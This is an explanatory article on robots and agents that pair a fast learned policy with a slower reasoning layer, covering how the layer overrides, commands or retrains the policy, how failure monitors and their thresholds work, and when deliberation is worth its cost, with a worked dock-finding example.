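# Reasoning layers over fast learned policies: monitoring, adjusting and directing their training

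## The two layers and the ways one can act on the other

Many robots, and some software agents, decide what to do using two computations that run at different speeds. The faster one is a *fast policy*, a learned function, nearly always a neural network, that turns an observation into an action in a single short computation, without search. The slower one is a *reasoning layer*, a module that plans, searches or reasons in language and affects the world mostly by acting on the fast policy. In a warehouse robot, the fast policy might steer around a pallet while the reasoning layer chooses another aisle because a locked gate blocks the usual one.

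Engineers build such pairs mainly for speed. But a module that can reason about the fast policy could in principle do more than supervise it. It could also decide what the policy practises, which rewards it learns from and how each experience changes it. At present, human engineers make most of these decisions beforehand, in a fixed training recipe. Whether a reasoning layer can make them better is an open question. Stating that question precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from reward.

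### States, actions, rewards

A *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the robot and the boxes are and how much charge the battery holds. An *action* is what the agent does next, and a *reward* is a number that scores the result. A *policy* is any rule that picks actions given states. The usual mathematical framework is the *Markov decision process*, which *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022) sets out step by step. At time $t$ the agent observes the state $s_t$ and chooses an action $a_t$. The action moves the world to a new state $s_{t+1}$ and yields a reward $r_t$, both with some randomness. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

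Agents care about more than the next reward, so the quantity to maximise is the *return*, which *Multicopy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) defines as the discounted sum of rewards to the end of the episode at time $T$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The discount $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The return can also be written recursively as $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and many learning algorithms use this form to improve an estimate of the return at one step from the estimate at the next. The best policy is the one with the highest *expected* return, averaged over the randomness in the world and in the policy itself.

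*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) sorts methods by when they do this maximising. Model-free reinforcement learning does it during training, compiling experience into a reactive policy that needs only a quick computation at run time. Planning does it at run time, by trying out candidate actions in a *world model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Model-based reinforcement learning does some of each. A fast policy and a planner can therefore be two solutions to the same problem.

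### What constrains a fast policy

The first constraint is latency. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the meaning of a scene (which objects are there, what the task requires) changes roughly once a second, while a robot arm has to react to slips and contacts 20 to 50 times a second. At 50 actions a second, each decision can take at most 20 milliseconds. Robot policies that run a large vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) at every step manage only 1 to 10 actions a second, according to *UniFS* (2026).

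Latency in turn limits the size of the network. Helix, an earlier two-speed robot system that Yang and colleagues describe, runs a model with 7 billion parameters at 7 to 9 updates a second and a policy with 80 million parameters at 200 updates a second. The fast network is about one ninetieth the size of the slow one, so it can store less knowledge, and it has no time to compensate by computing longer.

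A fast policy also tends to receive less information. In *LaST0* (2026), a robot model with a slow and a fast expert, the fast expert receives only the high-frequency camera image, while the slow expert receives the written instruction and a slower image stream. A camera frame also leaves things out, such as what is behind a closed door, so two states that call for different actions can look identical. A policy that uses only the current frame must treat them alike.

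The most important constraint for training is the limited range of situations in the training data. Engineers call a situation *out of distribution* when it is unlike those the policy was trained on. More data helps less than one might hope. Dupoux and colleagues argue that real-world data always contains unseen cases and keeps shifting over time, and that deployed models learn essentially nothing from encountering them. Failure also comes without warning. When Yang and colleagues gave their policy instructions that did not fit the scene, the robot kept manipulating whatever was there.

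### What the reasoning layer may be

In the most literal case, the reasoning layer searches over a world model, simulating possible futures and choosing the best. The world model can also be used more loosely. *ZimaBlue* (2026) describes AHA-WAM, a system in which a slow video-prediction model acts as planner and a fast action model as executor. The slow model supplies predictions about the scene that the fast model can reuse over many steps, instead of planning every movement itself.

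A planner over symbols works with a much coarser description, such as a list of named rooms to visit in order. In much recent robotics, the reasoning layer is a vision-language model. *ABot-N1* (2026), a navigation system, uses one with 4 billion parameters for deliberation. Its fast system is built on a 2-billion-parameter model, so it is fast only relative to the reasoning layer. The reasoning can also take a form other than sentences, as in *LaST0*, where the slow expert produces a chain of internal vectors.

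All of these take time, and the world changes in the meantime. *Token-Wise Latent Streaming from Slow Reasoners to Fast Planners* (2026) sorts earlier designs into three categories by how they handle this delay, and two of them show the trade-off most clearly. In a reason-then-act design, the robot stalls while its next sequence of actions is prepared, whereas in a dual-system design it keeps moving but follows outdated guidance.

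Yang and colleagues measured how much stale guidance can lower a policy's success rate. On one suite of simulated manipulation tasks, a policy trained at the rate at which its guidance refreshed succeeded 97.5% of the time. A policy trained with fresh guidance at every step, then deployed with guidance that refreshed only every two seconds, succeeded 61.4% of the time. Success rose to 95.5% when they gave the fast network the age of its guidance as an input and trained it on guidance of many ages. This improvement came from changing what the fast policy trained on, not from better reasoning. The 61.4% figure is for a policy that had never been trained on stale guidance, so it should not be taken as typical of two-speed designs.

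### Four ways of acting on the fast policy

The mechanisms differ most usefully in what they change and in how long the change lasts.

| Way of acting | What it changes | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Query or override | The action taken now | One decision |
| Command | The goal or skill the fast policy pursues | Some seconds |
| Re-parameterise | Weights, gains, objective or sampling inputs, with no further training | Until reset |
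| Direct training | The data, tasks, rewards or update rule behind the policy | Permanently, or until later training overwrites it |

To *query* is to inspect the action the fast policy proposes before allowing it, and to *override* is to replace that action with another. The simplest replacement is to do nothing. For the mismatched instructions above, Yang and colleagues trained a gate that checks whether the instruction fits the scene and freezes the robot if it does not. They made the negative examples simply by pairing scenes from one set of tasks with instructions from another, and report that the gate did not lower success on feasible tasks.

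A *command* gives the fast policy a goal and lets it choose the actions. The slow model in *ABot-N1* marks a goal as a point in the camera image, and the fast system steers towards that point until the next update arrives. Some commands name a whole skill with its own stopping rule, and researchers call such a skill an option. A command can only use abilities the fast policy already has.

*Re-parameterising* changes how observations map to actions without teaching the policy anything. Adaptive control, a long-standing method in control engineering, is similar. The controller re-estimates a physical parameter, such as the weight of a load, while it runs, and its rule for choosing actions changes with the estimate. Resetting the estimate to its starting value restores the old behaviour.

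*Directing training* changes the policy itself. The reasoning layer may choose the practice tasks and their order (a curriculum), supply worked solutions for the policy to imitate, write the reward, or adjust the update rule.

The longer an intervention's effects last, the more is at stake. A mistaken override spoils one action, but a mistaken reward or a badly chosen set of practice tasks changes the weights and so affects every later episode, including those in which the reasoning layer is switched off. Longer-lasting interventions also bring larger benefits, because an override has to be repeated each time the same difficulty comes up, whereas a trained-in improvement takes no extra computation to use. A system can combine the categories by recording an override and training on it later.

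### From hierarchical control to deliberate learning

Overriding and commanding are old ideas. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its chapter on agent architectures and hierarchical control, recommends a stack of controllers over a single reasoning engine between the sensors and the motors. It rejects the single engine because it is too slow and because reasoning about distant goals fits badly with quick reactions such as avoiding obstacles. The textbook bases the stack on work by Albus in 1981 and Brooks in 1986, and cites Simon's 1996 argument for the importance of hierarchical control. Each layer treats the layers beneath it as a virtual body. It uses its own memory, the reports from below, and the commands from above to compute a new memory, a report for the layer above, and a command for the layer below.

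The book's example is a delivery robot. The top layer holds a list of named locations, looks up the coordinates of the next one and passes them to the middle layer with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer steers the robot toward the target, turning left whenever a whisker sensor touches something, and then reports whether the robot arrived. If the robot ran out of time, the top layer moves on to the next location. The design has no way for that failure to change how the middle layer steers, so the robot will do no better the next time it meets the same obstacle.

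Laird and Mohan (2018), in *Learning Fast and Slow*, divide learning into levels. Level 1 consists of automatic mechanisms that run all the time and that the agent cannot start or stop, such as the basic update in reinforcement learning. Level 2 consists of deliberate strategies, such as rehearsing a phone number or practising a three-point shot. These strategies have no learning mechanism of their own, but they create experiences that Level 1 learns from. Without Level 2, they write, Level 1 algorithms are "prisoners to the agent's ongoing experience". Level 2 can pick which problems to work on, replay old episodes, imagine new ones or ask a teacher, but it takes time and competes with whatever else the agent should be doing. They add a Level 3 for deliberate changes to the Level 1 mechanisms themselves. Their examples for people include sleep and stimulants, and their example for machines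 comes from a television series.

Choosing practice tasks for a fast policy is a Level 2 activity in this scheme, and rewriting the policy's update rule is Level 3. Laird and Mohan illustrate Level 2 with Rosie, a robotic agent that has learned more than thirty puzzles and games from human instruction. Rosie learns new tasks faster when they overlap with old ones. But it always asks the instructor when a task definition is missing, and always reviews the episode straight after succeeding with help. Laird and Mohan say it does not reason about the best way to learn. Rosie is good evidence that deliberate activity can feed automatic learning, but because its strategy is fixed, it provides no evidence that choosing among strategies works better.

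Dupoux and colleagues propose a similar design, in which a controller called "System M" monitors low-dimensional signals such as prediction error and uncertainty. It selects what the other components learn from, alters their rewards, and switches them between acting, planning and learning. They want its core policy to be hardwired as a fixed table of when to explore, plan and act, found by an outer process modelled on evolution. Laird and Mohan's strategies instead draw on everything the agent knows and can improve with learning. Both groups think an agent should run its own training, but they disagree about whether the part in charge needs to *reason*. Dupoux and colleagues call System M a blueprint, and neither paper settles the disagreement by comparing a reasoning director with a fixed recipe on a matched budget, meaning the same data, computing power, robot time and human help.

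### Whether there are really two systems

Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, from which Laird and Mohan took their title, describes a quick, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Psychologists dispute whether these are two separate systems. De Neys (2021), in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, argues that no good evidence decides between two kinds of process and a single kind that varies by degree, and that an answer would not help explain the mechanisms of thought. A commentary, *Reframing Single- and Dual-Process Theories as Cognitive Models* (2021), accepts this only for the traditional version of the debate, which is about whether thought processes have one set of defining properties or two. *The Insidious Number Two* (2018) defends the two-process view, arguing that critics attack a long list of paired features that current theories do not need.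 *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation on how people learn to monitor and control their own thinking, treats the two systems as operating modes of one architecture.

Engineers can leave this question open, because they build both kinds of system. Helix joins two separate networks through a single vector. *Leap-VLA* splits one model into a slow half and a fast half, and *UniFS* draws signals at several speeds from a single vision-language model. In each case, a computation that uses more resources affects one that uses fewer, and one can measure the resources the path between them takes and the benefit it brings. Dupoux and colleagues caution that fast and slow are ways of *using* what a system has learned, with little bearing on how it learned it. A fast response can come from trial and error, from copying recorded examples, or from hours of planning.

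### A running example

The following example is invented, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. A robot has to cross a room to a charging dock. On a familiar layout, its fast policy gets there in 10 steps. On an unfamiliar layout, it wanders and needs 100. The robot also has a planner. Planning takes as long as 5 steps, and the robot then reaches the dock in 10 steps on either kind of layout, for a total of 15. The layout is unfamiliar in 2% of episodes.

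Each step carries a reward of −1, with no discounting, so the return is minus the number of steps. The fast policy on its own averages $0.98 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 100 = 11.8$ steps per episode. A policy that did as well in the slow 2% of episodes as in the rest would average 10. All the room for improvement, 1.8 steps per episode, comes from that 2%.

Each way of acting targets those 1.8 steps differently. The planner can override the fast policy for an episode, command it by giving it a short list of waypoints, or re-parameterise it, perhaps by widening the distance it keeps from furniture until the episode ends. The reasoning layer can also direct training at unfamiliar layouts to try to reduce the 100 itself. This takes practice now, and the benefit comes gradually, on one later episode in fifty. In every case, the net value of thinking further depends on whether the layout is unfamiliar.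 The example has so far supplied that fact, but the robot has to infer it from its sensors and from how the fast policy is behaving.

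## How the reasoning layer reads the fast policy

A reasoning layer that steps in only when needed has a *monitor*, which estimates whether the fast policy is doing well or is about to fail. The monitor computes a score from observable data such as the camera image, the policy's proposed actions or its network's activations, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

A lower threshold catches more failures but also produces more false alarms, so researchers often compare scores without fixing a threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect scoring gives 1. For a fixed threshold, *balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged, and chance is again 0.5.

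### Signals in the policy's own output

Many policies output a probability for every action. The entropy of that distribution,

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s)$$

is zero when one action has all the probability and largest when the policy spreads it evenly. The signal is nearly free, because the policy computes the probabilities anyway, and it picks out states in which no action stands out.

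Entropy has been a poor signal of failure on large robot policies. *SAFE* (2025) covers several *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. One of them, OpenVLA, produces its actions as a string of tokens, much as a language model produces words. When average token entropy was used to distinguish OpenVLA's failures from its successes, the AUROC was 0.45 on familiar tasks and 0.50 on new ones. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested entropy on the same model and got balanced accuracies between 0.49 and 0.52.

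Entropy can fail partly because a policy may be confident and wrong. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that earned more return, and in most states a single action is best, so training can drive the policy towards deterministic outputs. Some algorithms add an entropy bonus to slow this down. Training does not constrain entropy in situations that never came up, and the network may remain confident in them. In *RSCA*, Li reports entropy near 0.01 in a policy whose performance fell by 20–30% under changed conditions. With two actions, an entropy of 0.01 means picking the same one about 99.9% of the time. This is weak evidence for how common the problem is, because Li's two-layer design deliberately penalises entropy in the fast policy, and Li offers the accompanying proposition only as an illustration. The mechanism is plausible even without this evidence, and the near-chance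 results on OpenVLA show that low entropy does not guarantee competence.

Spread can also be high when the policy is doing well. For example, a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right will produce very different actions from one sample to the next. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) address this by drawing a batch of planned action sequences, sorting the predicted hand positions into bins, and summing the entropy of the binned positions over the steps of the plan. Two tight clusters then score lower than a wide scatter, however far apart the clusters are.

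Another option is to check whether the policy's plans agree with each other over time. Robot policies usually plan a short sequence of $h$ actions, carry out the first $k$ and plan again, so successive plans overlap by $h-k$ steps. In Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, this overlap supplies half of a monitor called Sentinel. At each replanning they measure a statistical distance $\hat D$ between the old and new distributions over the overlapping actions, and sum it over the run:

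$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat D\big(\bar\pi_{ik},\, \tilde\pi_{(i+1)k}\big), \qquad t = jk$$

Here $\bar\pi$ is the earlier plan's distribution over the shared steps and $\tilde\pi$ is the later one's. The score penalises jittering between left and right, but not keeping both open. It classified 96% of runs correctly on a simulated task in which two robots close a box. It caught only 44% of failures where the robot stalled or steadily did the wrong thing, so this signal, too, often misses behaviour that is confident but wrong.

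The consistency measure also has practical problems. Römer and colleagues found that a running total of it detects failed runs largely because they last longer, so the alarm comes late. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the calculation takes 1.45 seconds per step with 256 sampled plans, compared with about 0.04 seconds for the paper's own learned score. *ActProbe* (2026), a more recent proposal, still uses a consistency error but adds the magnitude of the planned actions, and claims that these two signals are enough.

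### Signals of unfamiliarity

A policy that is confidently wrong will not reveal it through its outputs, so many monitors ask instead whether the situation resembles anything in the training data. *Ensemble disagreement* is the classic method. An engineer trains $K$ networks, with different random starting points, to predict how the state will change after an action. Where there is plenty of data the networks agree, and elsewhere they tend to drift apart. Li measures this as

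$$U(s,a) = \big\lVert \mathrm{Var}_k\,[f_{\theta_k}(s,a)] \big\rVert_2$$

the size of the vector of variances across the $K$ predictions, and then averages it over several candidate actions. The score does not depend on how sharp the policy's action distribution is, so it can rise while entropy stays flat. But networks that share training data can share a mistake, and agreement between them is then worth little. Training and running $K$ networks also costs roughly $K$ times as much.

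*Random network distillation* needs only two networks. One, $g$, has random weights that never change, and the other, $f_\theta$, is trained to copy the output of $g$ on observations from successful runs. The score is the copying error, $\lVert f_\theta(o) - g(o)\rVert_2$, which tends to be small on familiar observations and larger on others. Xu and colleagues left ensembles out of their comparison partly because earlier work had found random network distillation better.

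Simplest of all is to store the past and measure distance to it. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, turn each observation into a short text description and then into an *embedding*, a vector that a language model produces so that similar meanings lie close together. For a new embedding $e_t$ and a store $\mathcal D_e$ of embeddings from uneventful operation, the score is

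$$s(e_t) = -\max_{e_i \in \mathcal D_e} \frac{e_i^\top e_t}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e_t\rVert}$$

which is high when even the closest past experience is not very close. A model with 110 million parameters is enough to compute it, and the detector runs 20 times a second on a small onboard computer.

All of these scores measure unfamiliarity, but a policy can succeed in an unfamiliar situation. When Agia and colleagues changed the size and shape of the box in the box-closing task, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. The three embedding-distance detectors they tried raised an alarm on every successful run.

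Römer and colleagues respond by raising an alarm only when the observations are unfamiliar (measured by random network distillation) and the planned actions have high entropy. Across five tasks, raising an alarm when *either* condition held caught essentially every failure but also flagged 95% of successful runs. Requiring both caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. That is a large improvement, but a monitor that interrupts a third of successful runs is still hard to use. The rule also misses failures in which the policy is confident despite an unfamiliar scene.

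Sinha and colleagues handle harmless novelty differently. When the fast alarm fires, a large language model reads the description of the scene and decides whether to carry on or switch to one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing a drone in a field. On text scenarios for an air taxi, GPT-4 chose a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones when it reasoned step by step, compared with 65% and 6% when it answered immediately.

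The drone keeps flying while the reasoner works, so the controller keeps every fallback reachable for as long as the reasoner might take. In practice, this slows the drone down. In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone reached the chosen fallback every time, compared with 23% of the time for a planner that ignored the delay. The simulation assumed a reply within 1.5 seconds, but the two remote language models that Sinha and colleagues timed on the real drone's computer averaged 3.1 and 18.9 seconds when reasoning step by step. The design works with slower replies only if the fallbacks can stay reachable that long, and current models would give different timings.

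### Signals of progress

The most direct signal to read from a fast policy is an estimate of how well it will do. Many reinforcement-learning agents already compute one with a *value function* $V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$ onwards. A monitor can raise an alarm when the prediction is low or drops suddenly. In the dock-finding example, where each step gives a reward of −1, a correct value function would give −10 at the start of a familiar layout and −100 at the start of an unfamiliar one. But the value function is a network trained on the same experience as the policy. On a layout unlike any in training, it may well output something near −10, because starting positions in training had about that value. Its predictions should be better for the kinds of problems that occurred in training, which might include a dropped object.

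Robot policies trained by imitation usually have no reward and hence no value function, but an engineer can add one. Xu and colleagues mention earlier work that trained a value function alongside an imitation policy to predict failures, and point out that it needed examples of failed runs. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, avoid that requirement. They take successful runs only, label each moment with the fraction of the run still to go, and fit a linear function from the policy's internal activations to that label. If every step costs the same, this is close to a rescaled value estimate. At run time the monitor compares the estimate $\hat\zeta$ with what the clock would predict, given the mean length $\mu_T$ of a successful run:

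$$s_t = \hat\zeta(o_t) - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\mu_T}\Big)$$

The score rises when a robot stops making progress while time keeps passing, for example after dropping its object, but it also rises when a run is merely slow. On six real manipulation tasks, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.78 and ran 5 to 20,000 times faster than monitors that call a separate large model.

The other half of Sentinel is such a separate model, a vision-language model that uses the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit to judge whether the robot is making progress. It needs the video, since GPT-4o classified every successful run in the box-closing task as a failure when given a single image. With video, it correctly classified 91% of them as successes. It took 14 seconds on average to answer, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a stalled robot is rarely an emergency.

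Sentinel's consistency check and video model miss different failures. On simulated failures of progress, adding the video model raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. On a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check alone caught 8 of 10 failures, the video model alone caught 9, and the combination caught all 10, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With so few runs, the differences on the real robot could easily be due to chance.

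Video models have improved since. Google's Gemini Robotics ER 2, released in July 2026, processes continuous video and can also hand tasks to robot policies. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that it places a frame in the correct one of five levels of progress 57.4% of the time, where guessing would be right about 20% of the time if the levels were equally common. For finding the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring, it reports an accuracy of 91.3% and a mean distance of 0.96 seconds. These are the developer's own figures, from a launch announcement, and they measure something narrower than monitoring because they don't include how often the model misses failures or raises false alarms. A model with this precision could decide when to move on to the next step of a task but could not react in time to catch a slipping cup, since a robot that acts 50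 times a second takes 48 actions in 0.96 seconds.

### Detectors that learn from failures

The scores described so far depend on someone's guess about what failure looks like, but a detector can learn this from enough recorded failures. *SAFE* describes a small network that takes the activations in the last layer of a vision-language-action model as input and outputs a failure score. It trains on successful and failed runs from many tasks, and then has to work on tasks it has never seen. The approach assumes that failures on different tasks produce similar activations. A plot of the activations supports this, since those from failing runs cluster in one region whatever the task. Averaged over four pairings of policy and simulator, the better version of the detector reached an AUROC of 0.78 on unseen tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best of the other methods. The detector adds less than a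 millisecond per decision.

*SAFE*'s training labels are crude because they mark every moment of a failed run as failing. If a robot grasps a carrot perfectly and then misses the bowl, the grasp is labeled as failing too. Park and colleagues drop this assumption and use a loss that pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one by some margin. The loss also finds the sharpest rise in score within each failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. The detector thereby learns roughly when things went wrong without being given labels for that moment. Their method improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 percentage points over the strongest earlier classifier.

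Bhardwaj and colleagues tested several of these signals on one policy, using 600 runs of six simulated tasks. For the column on unseen tasks, they trained on three tasks and tested on the other three, in all twenty combinations.

| Signal | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| *SAFE*, trained on failures | 0.930 | 0.896 |
| Density of internal activations (Xu and colleagues) | 0.904 | 0.634 |
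| Random network distillation (Römer and colleagues) | 0.874 | 0.661 |
| Entropy of planned actions (Römer and colleagues) | 0.793 | 0.843 |
| Consistency of successive plans (Agia and colleagues) | 0.477 | 0.482 |

The two novelty scores are excellent on the training tasks but lose most of their advantage over chance on new ones. The entropy of planned actions isn't fitted to training tasks, and it still works when the task changes. So entropy can be a useful signal if it is measured over whole plans instead of single tokens. The consistency score did very well in 2024 on small single-task policies but is no better than chance here. A signal's usefulness depends on the policy, so none of these numbers can be assumed to hold for a new robot. *SAFE* scores highest in both columns, but unlike the other four, it learned from 300 failed runs.

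### Setting the threshold

Most of these monitors set their thresholds by *conformal prediction*. The engineer records $M$ successful runs and notes the highest score in each. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to land at any rank among the $M+1$. Suppose the engineer has 50 runs and wants at most 10% false alarms. If the threshold is the 46th-lowest of the 50 scores, a new successful run exceeds it only by ranking in the top 5 of 51, which happens at most 9.8% of the time. This method works for any distribution of scores, but it needs enough runs. With 10, the number Agia and colleagues had for their real robot, no finite threshold can guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 11.

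Scores tend to change during a run, so Xu and colleagues use a threshold that varies with time. At each moment, it equals the mean score of the calibration runs plus a margin. This gives the same guarantee, that a new successful run's score will stay below the threshold from start to finish with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

The guarantee limits only false alarms. It does not bound missed failures, because the calibration runs contain no failures, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. It also assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that the new run and the recorded runs are equally likely to have occurred in any order. When conditions shift, the ranks are no longer equally likely and the bound is no longer guaranteed. This is a problem because detecting such shifts is a large part of the monitor's purpose.

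Xu and colleagues calibrated a set of methods on ordinary runs of a towel-folding robot, then tested them with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula on the table. In another task, they used a towel of a new colour. Most of the methods got worse under these conditions, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but it requires collecting those runs first. Moving a simulated camera by 10 centimetres, a milder shift, did not cause these problems.

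Retraining the fast policy is also a shift of this kind. New weights change the activations, the planned actions and the distribution of every score computed from them, so a threshold calibrated on the old policy is not guaranteed to work for the new one. A reasoning layer that directs training must keep recalibrating its monitor, or it will judge the effects of its decisions using a monitor that those decisions have made inaccurate.

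### What an alarm tells the robot

Suppose the robot looking for its charging dock has a monitor that gives its verdict at the start of each episode. It catches 90% of unfamiliar layouts and raises false alarms on 5% of familiar ones, which would be very good by the standards above. In 1,000 episodes there are 20 unfamiliar layouts, and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 familiar ones. The chance that an alarm means an unfamiliar layout is therefore

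$$P(\text{unfamiliar} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{0.018}{0.067} \approx 27\%$$

Nearly three in four alarms are false. The absence of an alarm is much more informative, since only 2 of the 933 episodes without one (about 0.2%) have an unfamiliar layout.

If the monitor caught every unfamiliar layout, the chance that an alarm is correct would rise only from 27% to 29%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 65%. The share of layouts that are unfamiliar matters just as much. In a building where a fifth of them are, the original monitor's alarms would be correct 82% of the time.

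If the robot plans whenever the alarm sounds, it plans in 67 of 1,000 episodes. In 49 of those, the fast policy alone would have reached the dock in 10 steps.

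## When deliberation is worth its cost

Planning wastes 5 steps in each of those 49 episodes. In each of the 18 episodes where the alarm is right, planning replaces 100 steps of wandering with a 15-step trip, which saves 85 steps. Over 1,000 episodes, planning saves 1,530 steps and wastes 245, so the robot saves a net 1,285 steps even though most of its alarms are false.

For a single decision, let $p$ be the probability that the layout is unfamiliar. The fast policy then needs $10 + 90p$ steps on average, while planning needs 15 on any layout. Planning is the better choice when

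$$10 + 90p > 15, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \tfrac{5}{90} \approx 5.6\%$$

Without a monitor, $p$ is 2% in every episode, so the robot should never plan. With a monitor, $p$ rises to 27% when there is an alarm, far above the break-even point, and falls to 0.2% when there is no alarm, far below it.

| When the robot plans | Mean steps per episode |
|---|---|
| Never | 11.8 |
| Always | 15.0 |
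| When the alarm sounds | 10.5 |
| Exactly when the layout is unfamiliar | 10.1 |

One correct alarm offsets 17 false ones, since 85 is 17 times 5. In this building, the monitor raises fewer than 3 false alarms per correct one. This ratio rises as unfamiliar layouts become rarer, reaching 17 when they make up about 0.33% of episodes. Below that rate, the robot does better by ignoring the alarms. If more than about 36% of layouts are unfamiliar, $p$ stays above 5.6% even when the monitor raises no alarm. The robot should then always plan, so the monitor is useful only between these two rates.

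A less accurate monitor is useful in fewer situations. If the dock robot's monitor had the 91% catch rate and 35% false alarm rate of Römer and colleagues' combined rule, the robot would plan needlessly 343 times per 1,000 episodes to catch 18 unfamiliar layouts. With about 19 false alarms per catch, it would do slightly worse than with no monitor. The same rule could still help a robot whose planner uses fewer resources or whose failures are more serious.

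### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) is the standard reference for the general form of this calculation. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to carry out, and its central quantity is the *value of computation*. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to select computations*, restate Russell and Wefald's definition as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent performs a computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing. In symbols,

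$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[V^*(b')\big] - U(b) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

Here $c$ is the computation, $b$ is the agent's current belief, and $b'$ is its belief after the computation. $U(b)$ is the expected utility of the action that looks best under belief $b$. $V^*(b')$ is the value of holding belief $b'$ with the option to keep computing, after subtracting a penalty for any further computation.

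Russell and Wefald's practical version assumes that the agent will act straight after this computation, so that $U(b')$ can stand in for $V^*(b')$:

$$\mathrm{VOC}_1(c,b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\big[U(b')\big] - U(b) - \mathrm{cost}(c)$$

The two versions agree for the dock robot because it plans at most once. Before planning, its best option is to follow the fast policy, so $U(b) = -(10 + 90p)$. After planning, $U(b') = -10$ on either kind of layout. Planning has a cost of 5, so its value is $90p - 5$, which is positive when $p$ exceeds 5.6%.

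The formula implies that a computation has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does. A planner that always recommends the fast policy's own action adds computation without any benefit, however difficult the situation. The value of deliberation therefore depends on both how likely the fast policy is to be wrong and how likely the slow module is to find something better.

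The idea was in use before 1991. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman's *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* defined a similar quantity, the expected value of computation, and applied it to a high-stakes medical problem in which a system had to decide how long to reason before acting. Russell and Wefald's *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* used the single-step assumption to choose which moves to examine in Othello. Their program soundly beat a standard search method that used the same evaluation function, and it examined significantly fewer positions. But the paper also showed that the single-step assumption does not hold in general.

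A small example shows how the assumption fails. An agent has one option that succeeds 70% of the time. A second option is untested, and its success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent can simulate the second option, with a small penalty for each simulation. After one simulated success, its estimate for the second option rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which is still below 70%. No single simulation can change the choice, so the single-step formula gives simulating a negative value and the agent stops. But two successes in a row would raise the estimate to 3/4. This happens one time in three, and switching options then raises the agent's chance of success by 5 percentage points. If the agent gives up after a first failure, it runs 1.5 simulations on average. Simulating is therefore worthwhile whenever the penalty per simulation is less than about 1.1 percentage points of success.

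### Thinking as a decision problem of its own

The difficult term to compute in the full definition is $V^*(b')$, because it depends on the value of every computation the agent might run next, which in turn depends on every computation after that. The number of possible sequences grows very quickly, and evaluating them uses up the time the agent was trying to save.

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, treat the choice of computations as a Markov decision process in its own right. A state in this process is the list of results that the agent's computations have produced so far. The available actions are to run another computation or to stop thinking and act. Each computation earns a reward of $-c$, and stopping earns the expected utility of the best-looking action. A policy $\pi$ for thinking therefore has the value

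$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[-cN + \max_i \mu_i(S_N)\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of computations before stopping and $\mu_i(S_N)$ is the estimated utility of action $i$ at that point. All the tools of reinforcement learning then apply to thinking as well as to acting.

One of their theorems shows that an optimal agent runs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. For the dock robot, always knowing the best route would save 1.8 steps per episode, and each plan costs 5 steps. An optimal robot therefore plans in at most 36% of episodes, however its monitor behaves.

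The limit applies only to the average, and a single decision can take much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. If simulated successes and failures of the second option keep alternating, each pair cancels out and leaves the agent as uncertain as it was at the start. If another simulation was worthwhile then, it is still worthwhile now, because the resources already used can't be recovered. Hay and colleagues use this case to refute the intuitive rule that an agent should never use more resources on deciding than the decision is worth.

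They also prove that whenever the single-step rule recommends further computation, the optimal policy computes too. The rule can therefore err only by stopping too early, so an engineer has more reason to doubt it when it recommends stopping.

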